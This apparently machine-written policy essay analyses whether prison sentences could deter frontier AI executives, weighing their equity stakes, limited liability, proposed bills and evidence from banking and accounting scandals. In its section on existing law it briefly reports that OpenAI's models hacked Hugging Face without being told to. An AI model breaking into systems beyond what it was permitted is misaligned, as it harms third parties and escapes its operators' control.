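# Can the threat of prison offset the equity upside of frontier AI leaders?

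## The question and the prison terms now proposed

Criminal deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. In the autumn of 2026, several members of the United States Congress proposed using it on the people who run frontier AI companies, the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that build the most capable AI systems. Here, a frontier AI leader is a founder or senior executive who can decide whether to train or release such a system.

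A prison sentence can take no more than the rest of a leader's life, while the leader's shares in the company (the leader's stake) may be worth tens of billions of dollars, with no obvious ceiling if the company builds a technology that reshapes the world economy. This asymmetry makes deterrence difficult, but less so than it seems, because hardly anyone risks prison for the whole stake. A leader who delays a release for six months to fix a safety problem still owns the shares. The threat therefore has to outweigh only the marginal gain, which is the difference between what the leader gets from one dangerous decision and what the safer alternative would bring.

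Fines may be enough to deter ordinary harms. But an AI disaster could cost more than any company is worth. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and its shareholders do not owe the rest. Once a fine exceeds the company's assets, raising it does not strengthen the threat, whereas a person can be imprisoned regardless of the company's finances.

### The deterrence condition

The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* treated the would-be offender as someone weighing a gamble. Becker's offender compares the satisfaction (economists call it utility) that the crime brings on average, allowing for the odds of punishment, with the satisfaction of staying within the law. For a frontier AI leader the gamble has two outcomes. Either nothing happens to the leader, who enjoys the marginal gain, or the leader goes to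 prison and the gain disappears. The leader refrains when

p × D > (1 − p) × U

- **p** is the probability of punishment: the chance, as the leader sees it, that the dangerous decision ends in a prison term actually served. Discovery, charge, conviction and sentence all have to happen, so p is smaller than the chance of any one of them.
- **U** is the utility of the marginal gain.
- **D** is the disutility of prison, meaning how bad the term is for the person facing it, on the same scale as U.

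This inequality is the deterrence condition. Setting its two sides equal gives p × D = U − p × U, and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = U / (U + D)

If the harm of prison equals the gain, p* is 50 per cent, so the leader refrains only when punishment is more likely than not. p* falls to 10 per cent if the harm is nine times the gain, and rises to 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the harm. As U grows without limit while D stays fixed, p* approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. A bounded penalty can therefore, in principle, deter a leader even when the gain is enormous, but only if punishment is close to certain.

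That result depends on the leader losing the gain on conviction. If the leader keeps the shares and their growth throughout the sentence, the condition becomes p × D > U, and when U is larger than D, even p = 1 is not enough. A prison sentence does not by itself take away anyone's shares, so the more hopeful version of the formula applies only if another rule takes the gain away.

U and D measure satisfaction rather than dollars, and how dollars convert to satisfaction depends on a person's attitude to risk. For example, someone might have to choose between $50 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, which also averages $50. A risk-averse person takes the certain $50, a risk-neutral person has no preference, and a risk-seeking person takes the coin toss.

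The usual way to quantify risk aversion is log utility, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Suppose a person with $1,000 in savings is offered a coin toss that would cost her $500 on tails. Tails would halve her savings, so she is indifferent to the toss only if heads would double them, which requires a $1,000 prize. She would refuse the toss if the prize were $500, even though she would break even on average.

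Under log utility, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so going from $10 billion to $20 billion is worth no more to a billionaire than going from $1,000 to $2,000 is to the saver. Multiplying a fortune by a thousand is only about ten doublings. Log utility has no ceiling, but it rises so slowly that even a gain with no dollar limit may produce a fairly modest U. A risk-neutral leader, by contrast, values each extra billion equally. The same sentence, with the same odds of serving it, could therefore deter a leader with log utility but not a risk-neutral one.

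### What the law already threatens

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking statute, might already apply to an AI leader whose systems break into other people's computers. On a first conviction, it allows up to ten years in prison for intentionally damaging a computer and up to five for recklessly causing damage after an intentional break-in. The obstacle is that prosecutors must show that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

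Those words fit the incidents of 2026 badly. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to the act as it now stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, disagreed in part, saying that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, because by the third or fourth the industry knew what its agents could do.

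The federal government has so far directed prosecutors toward criminals who use AI agents, rather than the people who decide to build and release them. *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) notes that a presidential order of June 2026 told the Department of Justice to give priority to bad actors who employ AI agents.

The two state laws written specifically for frontier developers carry only civil penalties, so executives do not face prison under either. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as "very light-touch"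 and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Two other developments come closer to a personal threat. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Dickinson Wright. That case is civil, and Florida is asking for an injunction. The GUARD Act, a bill to protect children from AI chatbots, contains criminal penalties, but they fall on companies, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, which shows that criminal sanctions for AI firms can win support from both parties, at least where the victims are children.

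### The two bills in Congress

Two federal proposals go further. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The comparison below relies on Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, for the first proposal and on a report by MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, for the second.

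| | Sanders–Casar | Hawley–Murphy |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any person or entity | Operators, who run AI agents, and developers, who build them |
| Conduct | Developing or deploying superintelligent AI; breaking or evading a temporary pause on advanced AI development | Operators: running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss. Developers: failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking |
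| Mental state | None in the summary | Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes the damage. Developers: knowing, or having reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Longest prison term | 20 years | No figure in MeriTalk's report |
| Status | "Forthcoming" on 3 September 2026, with no full text yet | Announced 1 October 2026; still a proposal on 9 November |

The Sanders–Casar proposal would create a conduct offence, which punishes the dangerous act whether or not harm follows. Its reach therefore depends largely on how it defines that act. It treats a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first definition might cover products already on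 sale. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

The lack of a specified mental state matters for the same reason. The penalty would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause, and in American criminal law an attempt ordinarily requires intent. The final text might keep that requirement or drop it. Until the sponsors settle the wording, leaders cannot know whether it is a crime if their company trains a system that turns out more capable than anyone expected.

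For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning forced dissolution. Dissolving the company would destroy most of the value of its shares, so a convicted leader would leave prison without the gain, which a prison term alone cannot ensure. Together, the two penalties fit the more hopeful version of the deterrence formula, in which conviction cancels U.

The sponsors also describe 20 years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but some of those penalties are much heavier. Since 2004, the Atomic Energy Act has set a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life for unlawfully making or possessing an atomic weapon. Congress has therefore already authorized life imprisonment for crimes involving a technology it regarded as catastrophic.

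Hawley and Murphy's bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to AI agents. At least for operators, it would create a result offence, one that requires the harm to occur. For developers, it would replace the question of whether anyone meant to break in with easier questions about what the company knew and whether it took reasonable precautions. In a *Washington Post* article two days before the announcement, Hawley had written of charging companies that know their agents are capable of crime, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The announced standard is wider because "had reason to know" also covers companies that should have found out and did not.

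It is harder to say how far the bill threatens leaders personally. Murphy said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that it "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time". But the duties fall on "developers" and "operators", which in practice are mostly corporations and cannot go to prison. To imprison a chief executive, a prosecutor would have to connect the company's failure to that person's conduct. The length of the prison term is also uncertain. Hawley said that his legislation would increase criminal penalties, so the five- and ten-year terms in the present act may not be the right guide.

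Axios found it unclear how much support the Sanders–Casar proposal would attract. RedState, which opposed Hawley's bill, thought it unlikely that any proposal like it would advance so late in the session (*Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts*, 2026). Bills that the two chambers have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

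### Two opening positions

The case for prison begins with the fact that a company cannot serve an executive's sentence. A firm can pay a fine, hire the lawyers, buy insurance and pass the cost to shareholders or customers, so an executive who expects this may treat the penalty as a business expense. A commentator in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that AI leaders should understand that they may lose all their money and also spend much of the rest of their lives in prison. He draws a comparison with drunk driving, which the law punishes because driving drunk makes an accident much more likely. His argument concerns disasters smaller than extinction, such as an AI system that breaks into a city's traffic controls or falsifies the data in a drug trial. He expects state prosecutors to act where federal ones would not.

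Politicians have made similar arguments with varying precision. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said that anyone creating an AI that does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanction", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*. He did not say which he preferred. Hawley has promised that his bill will give companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". At a Senate hearing the day before he announced the bill, he predicted only that companies facing liability would pay "a little bit more attention" to how they develop their models.

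Sanders's case is more about broken promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, his office pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their ability to control it, and accused all three of taking no meaningful steps to keep that promise. Breaking such a promise now carries no penalty, and a prison term would add one. OpenAI would dispute that it has taken no meaningful steps. In its defence against a lawsuit over the hacking, it has cited a slowdown in its development work and a model it held back on safety grounds, as Dickinson Wright recounted.

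The opposite view is that no prison term can match such stakes. D is capped at life in prison, which may mean thirty years for an executive in late middle age. U may include a fortune larger than any in history and, for someone who believes the technology will decide the future, much besides money. If U is many times D, deterrence requires near-certain punishment, which no legal system achieves against well-defended executives. A leader who expects to win the race may also doubt that any government would still want to prosecute afterwards. This argument is valid, but it assumes that the marginal gain is nearly as large as the whole stake and that utility rises in proportion to money, and the second assumption is false under log utility.

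Most opponents of the bills in Congress make other arguments. At the hearing, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized the need to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. RedState objected on principle that the blame for a hack belongs to the hacker, and compared the bill to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. The comparison fits an agent used by a criminal better than one that broke in without being told to. RedState also predicted a "chilling effect" on the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the view that penalties cannot influence these leaders. Both could be true, because damages can slow a company by draining its funds, while a prison term can slow it only by influencing the few people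 who might serve it.

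## What AI leaders stand to gain, and how limited liability caps their losses

How much a leader gains from a dangerous decision depends first on how much of the company they own. Some leaders own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and at least one owns almost none. These holdings became much easier to find in 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public and OpenAI's president had to state the value of his stake in court.

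### What each leader owns

| Leader | Role | Stake | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | $19.7 billion | November 2026, offer price |
| Daniela Amodei | President, Anthropic | $19.8 billion | November 2026, offer price |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer, Anthropic | $20.0 billion | November 2026, offer price |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | $19.8 billion | November 2026, offer price |
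| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer, Anthropic | $19.8 billion | November 2026, offer price |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect, Anthropic | $19.9 billion | November 2026, offer price |
| Christopher Olah | Interpretability research lead, Anthropic | $19.9 billion | November 2026, offer price |
| Greg Brockman | President, OpenAI | Nearly $30 billion | May 2026, his court testimony |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | No direct stake | October 2026, his own statement |
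| Elon Musk | Chief executive, SpaceX (merged with xAI) | Over $900 billion, some of it conditional | August 2026, regulatory filing and market price |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | About $222 billion (whole fortune, nearly all Meta shares) | 12 November 2026, Bloomberg estimate |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | No reliable public figure | Employee of Alphabet |

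The Anthropic figures come from CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, which valued the shares the founders kept at the $83 offer price. Each founder also sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million before tax (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

The share price has since fallen as low as $73.85, on 25 November, and risen to $122.18, on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Dario Amodei's holding therefore rose in value from about $17.5 billion to about $29 billion in eight days. The examples below use $20 billion, its value at the offer price.

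For now the founders cannot turn most of this wealth into cash. Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that they may have to wait up to a year before selling more. Dario and Daniela Amodei took part in two earlier tender offers, in which staff could sell shares privately, so they may have more than $280 million in cash.

All seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropic causes, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. Even a founder who keeps the pledge may care about the full $20 billion, because a higher share price means more money for the causes.

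Each founder owns only about 1.3 per cent of Anthropic, but together they control 50.1 per cent of the shareholder votes through a company that holds a single special share. They keep this majority as long as they collectively hold at least 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they owned at the listing, so they could sell or give away the other 98 per cent without losing it. However, Mint reports that their votes do not cover the directors whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, has the right to appoint.

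OpenAI president Greg Brockman told the court that he had put none of his own money into the company, in which he holds a stake worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He received his shares in 2018, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would make money. When Musk's lawyer confronted him with a 2017 journal entry that read "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", Brockman replied that pay had been secondary to the mission, according to the Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). Forbes later put his fortune at $25.5 billion, as Park (2026) reported in *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*. Nolan (2026), in *The big questions looming over OpenAI’s trillion-dollar IPO*, estimated that his stake could reach $35 billion if the company were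 worth $1 trillion.

Altman has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI, through an old investment in the start-up investor Y Combinator (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He now calls not taking shares a mistake, partly because it made people trust him less. NDTV Profit reports that his salary is about $76,000 a year and that most of his wealth comes from stakes in other companies, such as Reddit and Stripe. His stake in OpenAI therefore gives him almost no financial reason to take risks with AI.

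Musk owns 48.4 per cent of SpaceX and controls more than 82 per cent of its votes, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*. His stake includes 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will fully own only if the company meets extraordinary targets, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Stock Rises Overnight*. Those shares were worth about $180 billion at the August price. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so only part of his stake's value depends on AI.

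Zuckerberg's figure is Bloomberg's estimate of his whole fortune, published in International Business Times Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). He has long controlled a majority of Meta's votes, and most of the company's revenue comes from advertising. Hassabis is in a weaker position than either of them. He co-founded DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014, and he now runs it as an employee whose superiors could overrule or dismiss him. He may own many Alphabet shares, but Alphabet is so large that a single model release would probably change their value only slightly.

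### From the stake to the marginal gain

A leader who delays a release keeps their shares, so the marginal gain from releasing on time is usually only a fraction of the stake. Suppose a founder with a $20 billion stake delays a release by six months, and the share price falls by 5 per cent. The marginal gain from releasing on time would have been $1 billion.

Five per cent is a reasonable guess for how much a serious delay would reduce a company's value. An investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year would pay about 4.7 per cent less for a company if all its future profits arrived six months late. Delaying one model would push back only some of those profits, so the fall should be smaller unless customers leave for a rival. Anthropic's share price rose by 9.3 per cent on 3 December, so the value of its founders' shares can change by more in one day than this delay would cost them.

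The same 5 per cent fall would cost Brockman about $1.5 billion, Zuckerberg $11 billion, Musk $45 billion and Altman almost nothing. However, a late AI model is unlikely to take 5 per cent off the value of a company that also launches rockets or sells advertising.

OpenAI has already made such a decision: it ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Brockman therefore had to wait to sell his shares on a public market, but he still owned them.

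The marginal gain is much larger for a leader who believes that the first company to build a far more powerful system will take most of the market. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, lists the advantages that might go to the first company: a disproportionate share of customers, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical influence. Suppose a founder thinks that her stake will be worth $100 billion if her company wins and nothing if it loses, and that the company has a 20 per cent chance of winning. On average the stake is worth $20 billion, as before. But if a six-month delay would cut the chance of winning to 10 per cent, the delay costs her $10 billion:

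marginal gain = fall in the chance of winning × value of winning = 0.10 × $100 billion

The stake has the same value in both examples, but the belief about the race makes the marginal gain ten times as large. The gain could be even larger if the founder is more optimistic than the stock market. If she expects a winning stake to be worth $1 trillion, the same ten percentage points are worth $100 billion to her, which is five times what she could sell all her shares for. The argument that a leader who waits "still owns the shares" is then much weaker.

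However, this calculation assumes that her rivals keep going while she waits. A law that threatened every leader with prison would slow them too. If all the companies delayed by six months, nobody's chance of winning would change much, and the marginal gain would fall back toward $1 billion. The law would have less effect on a founder who mainly fears a competitor in a country where it does not apply.

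### Why shares can reward risk

In the examples so far, a bad outcome has meant a lower share price. A share price cannot fall below zero, so a risky project can be more attractive to shareholders than a safe one with the same average result.

Shares resemble a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. The option holder profits if the price rises above that level and can walk away if it does not. Similarly, shareholders in a company with debts receive whatever is left after the company has paid what it owes. If it owes more than it has, they get nothing, but limited liability means they do not have to pay the difference.

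For example, suppose a company owes its lenders $100 billion and can choose between two projects:

| | Company's value | Shareholders receive | Lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $120 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Risky project, good outcome (50%) | $160 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Risky project, bad outcome (50%) | $80 billion | $0 | $80 billion |
| Risky project, on average | $120 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |

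The company is worth $120 billion on average with either project, but choosing the risky one moves $10 billion of that from the lenders to the shareholders. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this incentive in their 1976 article *Theory of the Firm*. They pointed out that lenders who expect it will charge more for their loans or restrict what the company may do, so the shareholders end up paying for it.

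The people an AI disaster might harm cannot protect themselves in this way. If a company's system shuts down a hospital, the company owes the patients compensation, which makes them its creditors. But they never agreed to lend it anything, and they had no chance to demand a higher price or a safer product beforehand.

The option effect is weak when a company is worth far more than it owes, because almost any loss then falls on the shareholders. For example, Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). With the share price at $83, a 10 per cent fall would reduce the value of such an option by slightly more than 10 per cent, so its owner has about as much to lose as an ordinary shareholder. Likewise, founders bear their share of almost any loss from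 everyday business decisions. Limited liability helps them only when the harm is large enough to threaten the whole company.

Musk's conditional shares are closer to a true gamble. Some require SpaceX to be worth several trillion dollars, and one award, connected partly with the xAI merger, also requires data centres in space with enormous computing capacity. A cautious strategy that kept SpaceX at its present value would earn him nothing on those shares, while a risky one might pay off. But they make up only about a fifth of his holding, and the rest would lose value if the risky strategy failed.

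### When the harm exceeds the company's value

A person is judgment-proof if they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. The legal scholar Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people take too little care, because they can lose no more than their assets, however large the harm. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because it would partly cover damages they would never have paid.

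Friedman argues that every frontier AI company is in this position. He compares Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. CNA put Anthropic's market value at about $1.6 trillion on 3 December. On paper, the company could pay for damage on Katrina's scale, and a founder with 1.3 per cent of the shares would bear about $1.6 billion of the bill. A disaster on the scale of the pandemic would leave at least 90 per cent of the bill unpaid. The actual shortfall would be larger, because investors would sell their shares as soon as they learned of the disaster.

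A founder's financial loss is therefore

loss = fraction of the company owned × the smaller of the harm and the company's value

Once the harm exceeds the company's value, making it ten times worse costs the founder nothing more.

Limited liability can make a company refuse a precaution that is clearly worth taking. Suppose a company worth $1.6 trillion faces a 2 per cent chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, and a precaution would cut that chance to 1 per cent. On average, the precaution saves society $160 billion but saves the company only $16 billion, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the precaution costs $50 billion, it is worth taking for society as a whole but leaves the shareholders worse off on average.

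A founder who owns 1.25 per cent of this company, a stake of $20 billion, faces the same choice on a smaller scale. The founder's share of the precaution's cost is $625 million and the expected saving is $200 million, which leaves a gap of $425 million. If prison can follow only from an actual disaster, the precaution reduces the chance of prison by at most one percentage point. For the fear of prison to close the gap, a risk-neutral founder would have to consider the sentence as bad as losing $42.5 billion, even if every disaster led to a conviction. A result offence therefore does less to encourage precautions against rarer disasters.

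A conduct offence would avoid this difficulty by making it a crime to skip the precaution. If the founder expected a 10 per cent chance of prison for skipping it, a sentence they considered as bad as losing $4.25 billion would be enough to deter them.

Suing the founders personally would not close the gap either. Limited liability protects people as shareholders, but a court can still order executives to pay for harm they wrongfully caused. Most of a founder's fortune, though, is shares in the same company. After a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, an Anthropic founder might have little more than the $280 million in cash, a tiny fraction of a $16 trillion bill.

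Friedman proposes making the other frontier companies pay what the responsible one cannot, with riskier companies paying more. Total payments would still be capped, but at the value of the industry rather than of one company, and rivals would have a reason to watch one another.

### A gamble with a $20 billion stake

A simple gamble shows how much the founder's attitude to risk matters. Suppose the safe course leaves a founder with his $20 billion stake. The risky course has a 60 per cent chance of doubling it to $40 billion and a 40 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that makes the shares worthless. On average the risky course is worth

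0.6 × $40 billion + 0.4 × $0 = $24 billion

A risk-neutral founder takes the gamble because he gains $4 billion on average. His expected gain is the same whether the harm to everyone else is $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

Now suppose that prison may follow a disaster. Call the chance of prison after a disaster r, and let C be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the founder as the sentence. Prison deters him if

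0.4 × r × C > $4 billion, which means r × C > $10 billion

If every disaster led to prison, the sentence would have to be as bad for him as losing $10 billion to deter him. If only one disaster in four did, it would have to be as bad as losing $40 billion, which is twice his stake. This is the less hopeful version of the deterrence condition, p × D > U, with p equal to 0.4 × r, where r is the share of disasters that lead to prison. The disaster would already have made his shares worthless, so he would not lose them through the conviction.

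These numbers assume a result offence, which is punishable only if the harm occurs. If the law punished the risky decision itself, and prison were certain whether or not the gamble paid off, a sentence as bad as losing $4 billion would be enough.

The obvious reply is that hardly anyone would bet a $20 billion fortune on those odds. A founder with log utility would not. Suppose he has $280 million in cash from the shares he sold, so that this is all he has left after a disaster. His satisfaction is the natural logarithm of his wealth, in billions of dollars:

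- **Safe course:** ln(20.28) = 3.01
- **Risky course:** 0.6 × ln(40.28) + 0.4 × ln(0.28) = 1.71

He refuses the gamble even without the threat of prison, because it is worth only as much to him as a certain $5.5 billion. He would accept only if the chance of success were above about 86 per cent, whereas a risk-neutral founder needs just over 50 per cent. Even if he cares only about the fifth of the shares he would keep after his charitable pledge, he still prefers the safe course, by 1.45 to 0.76.

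More money outside the company would make him more willing to take risks, since a disaster would hurt him less. But he would need about $31 billion outside it before accepting this gamble, and no Anthropic founder is likely to have close to that.

Log utility alone does not guarantee caution, because a large enough prize still makes the gamble attractive. With the odds still at 60 to 40, the founder with log utility would take the gamble if success brought him at least about $350 billion, rather than $40 billion. A leader who expects AI to transform the economy might believe that such a gain is possible.

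But it makes prison a much stronger threat. Suppose both founders believe that success would bring them $1 trillion. To deter the risk-neutral founder, r × C must now exceed $1.45 trillion, which no prison sentence could plausibly match. The founder with log utility is also tempted, but if every disaster led to prison, a sentence would deter him if he thought it worse than seeing his remaining $280 million fall to about $59 million. If only one disaster in four led to prison, the sentence would have to be as bad as a fall to about half a million dollars. Many people would probably rather live on half a million dollars than spend decades in prison, though very rich people may see that choice differently.

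It is hard to tell from the listing which of the two the Anthropic founders resemble. Each sold only about 1.4 per cent of their shares, whereas someone with log utility would normally want to spread so large a fortune across many investments. But founders who sell heavily at a listing may frighten other investors, and the Anthropic founders could have kept their shares for that reason alone.

### Evidence from banks and accounting scandals

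The 2008 financial crisis offers some evidence on whether executives take excessive risks when they share in the gains but not all of the losses. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed that year, had paid their executives largely in shares. Many people believed that these executives could not have gambled knowingly, because they lost so much of their own money.

Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann challenged this view in *The Wages of Failure* (2010). They found that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns together received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman received about $1 billion. Both totals were much more than the executives' holdings had been worth at the start of the period, so they made a large net gain even though the collapse wiped out most of the shares they still held.

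Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz came to a different conclusion in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), which covered nearly a hundred American banks. They found that chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and suffered large losses as a result. Banks whose chief executives held more options did not perform worse. If anything, banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. Fahlenbrach and Stulz took these findings as a sign that the chief executives had mistakenly believed their decisions were good for shareholders.

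The two findings are compatible, because an executive's wealth can fall far below its peak and still exceed what it was when the risky strategy began. Judging whether the strategy paid would require knowing what the executive would have earned by being careful, which neither study could observe. The Anthropic founders look more like the chief executives who kept their shares, at least until they are free to sell. If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right about the cause, that resemblance is not entirely reassuring, because prison does little to deter a leader who sincerely expects nothing to go wrong.

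Banks are also an imperfect comparison because they borrow so much. Lehman's assets were about thirty times its shareholders' own funds, so a modest loss was enough to push it toward the point where limited liability protects shareholders. A frontier AI company financed mainly by selling shares is much further from that point in ordinary business.

Research on false accounts is closer to the question of prison, since executives can go to prison for accounting fraud. Inflating profits also resembles hiding a safety problem, because both keep the share price up by withholding bad news. In *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting* (2006), Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. Misreporting was more common when the chief executive's options gained more from a rising share price, but they found no such link for ordinary shares.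 They attributed the difference to option holders losing less than shareholders when the truth comes out and the price falls.

Other researchers disagree about how strong the connection is. Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew compared 50 companies that regulators had accused of accounting fraud with companies that had not been accused, and found no consistent link between the accusations and executives' shares and options. A later study by Christopher Armstrong and colleagues (2013) may explain why the results vary. It found that misreporting was more strongly related to how much executives gain when the share price becomes more volatile than to how much they gain when it rises. That fits the option theory, but also suggests that a large holding of ordinary shares, which is what most AI founders have, is less dangerous than its size implies.

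## How heavily a prison term weighs on a very rich person

A prison term takes away years of a founder's life, control of the company, reputation, and the use of money already made. The lost years are the easiest part to measure. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that American men in the top 1 per cent of incomes could expect to live to about 87. A 20-year sentence would therefore take almost half the time a 45-year-old founder had left. Good behaviour can shorten a federal sentence by about 15 per cent, which would bring this one down to 17 years.

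An imprisoned AI leader would probably keep his shares, and perhaps the votes attached to them, but someone else would have to run the company, because federal prison rules forbid inmates to conduct a business without permission. If he believes the next few years will decide who builds the most powerful AI, even a short term could make him miss them.

His money would also become much less useful. Federal inmates can spend only a few hundred dollars a month at the prison shop, however much they own outside. A rich prisoner can still support a family, give to charity and hire excellent lawyers, and the rest of his fortune will be there when he gets out. But he loses more of what money can buy than a poor prisoner does, because he could buy more before.

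### Could a fine hurt as much?

If how bad prison is for a founder can be measured mainly by what he would pay to avoid it, the government could fine him that amount instead. Two law professors, Richard Posner and John Coffee, disagreed about this in the same 1980 issue of a law journal. Posner argued that courts should fine affluent white-collar criminals rather than imprison them, because a large enough fine would deter them as well at a lower cost to society. Coffee (1980), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, called fines an inefficient way to deter crimes within organisations and wanted the law to focus on the individual decision-maker.

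Dau-Schmidt (1984) explains in *Sentencing Antitrust Offenders* that Posner was building on Becker, who assumed that for every jail term there is a fine the offender would find equally bad. A fine moves money from the offender to the government. Prison destroys the offender's earnings and freedom without giving them to anyone else, and taxpayers also pay the guards. If both deter equally well, prison makes sense only for people who cannot afford the fine.

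Suppose a founder with a $20 billion fortune would give up $18 billion to avoid a 20-year sentence. An $18 billion fine would then be as bad for him as the sentence, and the public would be $18 billion richer. Existing fines are far smaller. Congress raised the maximum fine for an individual to $250,000 in 1984, according to *Why Price Fixers Should Go to Prison* (1988). An Anthropic founder's stake changes by about that much whenever the share price moves by a tenth of a cent. The usual limit for a federal felony is still $250,000, although a court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the offence.

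Posner and Becker knew that the legal maximum fines were too low to replace prison, but a legislature could raise them. A harder problem for their view is that most of a founder's wealth is in shares of the company that might cause the disaster. A court could collect $18 billion while the company was thriving, though it might have to take the shares themselves, since selling so many at once would lower the price. If the disaster bankrupted the company, there would be little left to collect.

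In that situation, prison is the right penalty under Posner's own theory. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, argued that the state needs penalties such as imprisonment because the damages needed to deter crime would so often exceed what offenders can pay. His reasoning therefore supports fines for a conduct offence, which a court can punish before anything goes wrong, and prison for a result offence that follows a catastrophe.

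The threat of prison may persuade a founder to pay a fine he can afford. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable* shows that, if the government cannot see how rich offenders are, a long enough prison sentence for those who don't pay can make the wealthy prefer a large fine to pretending they are poor. Founders' shares in listed companies are hard to hide because the companies have to disclose large holdings, but cash and private investments are easier to conceal.

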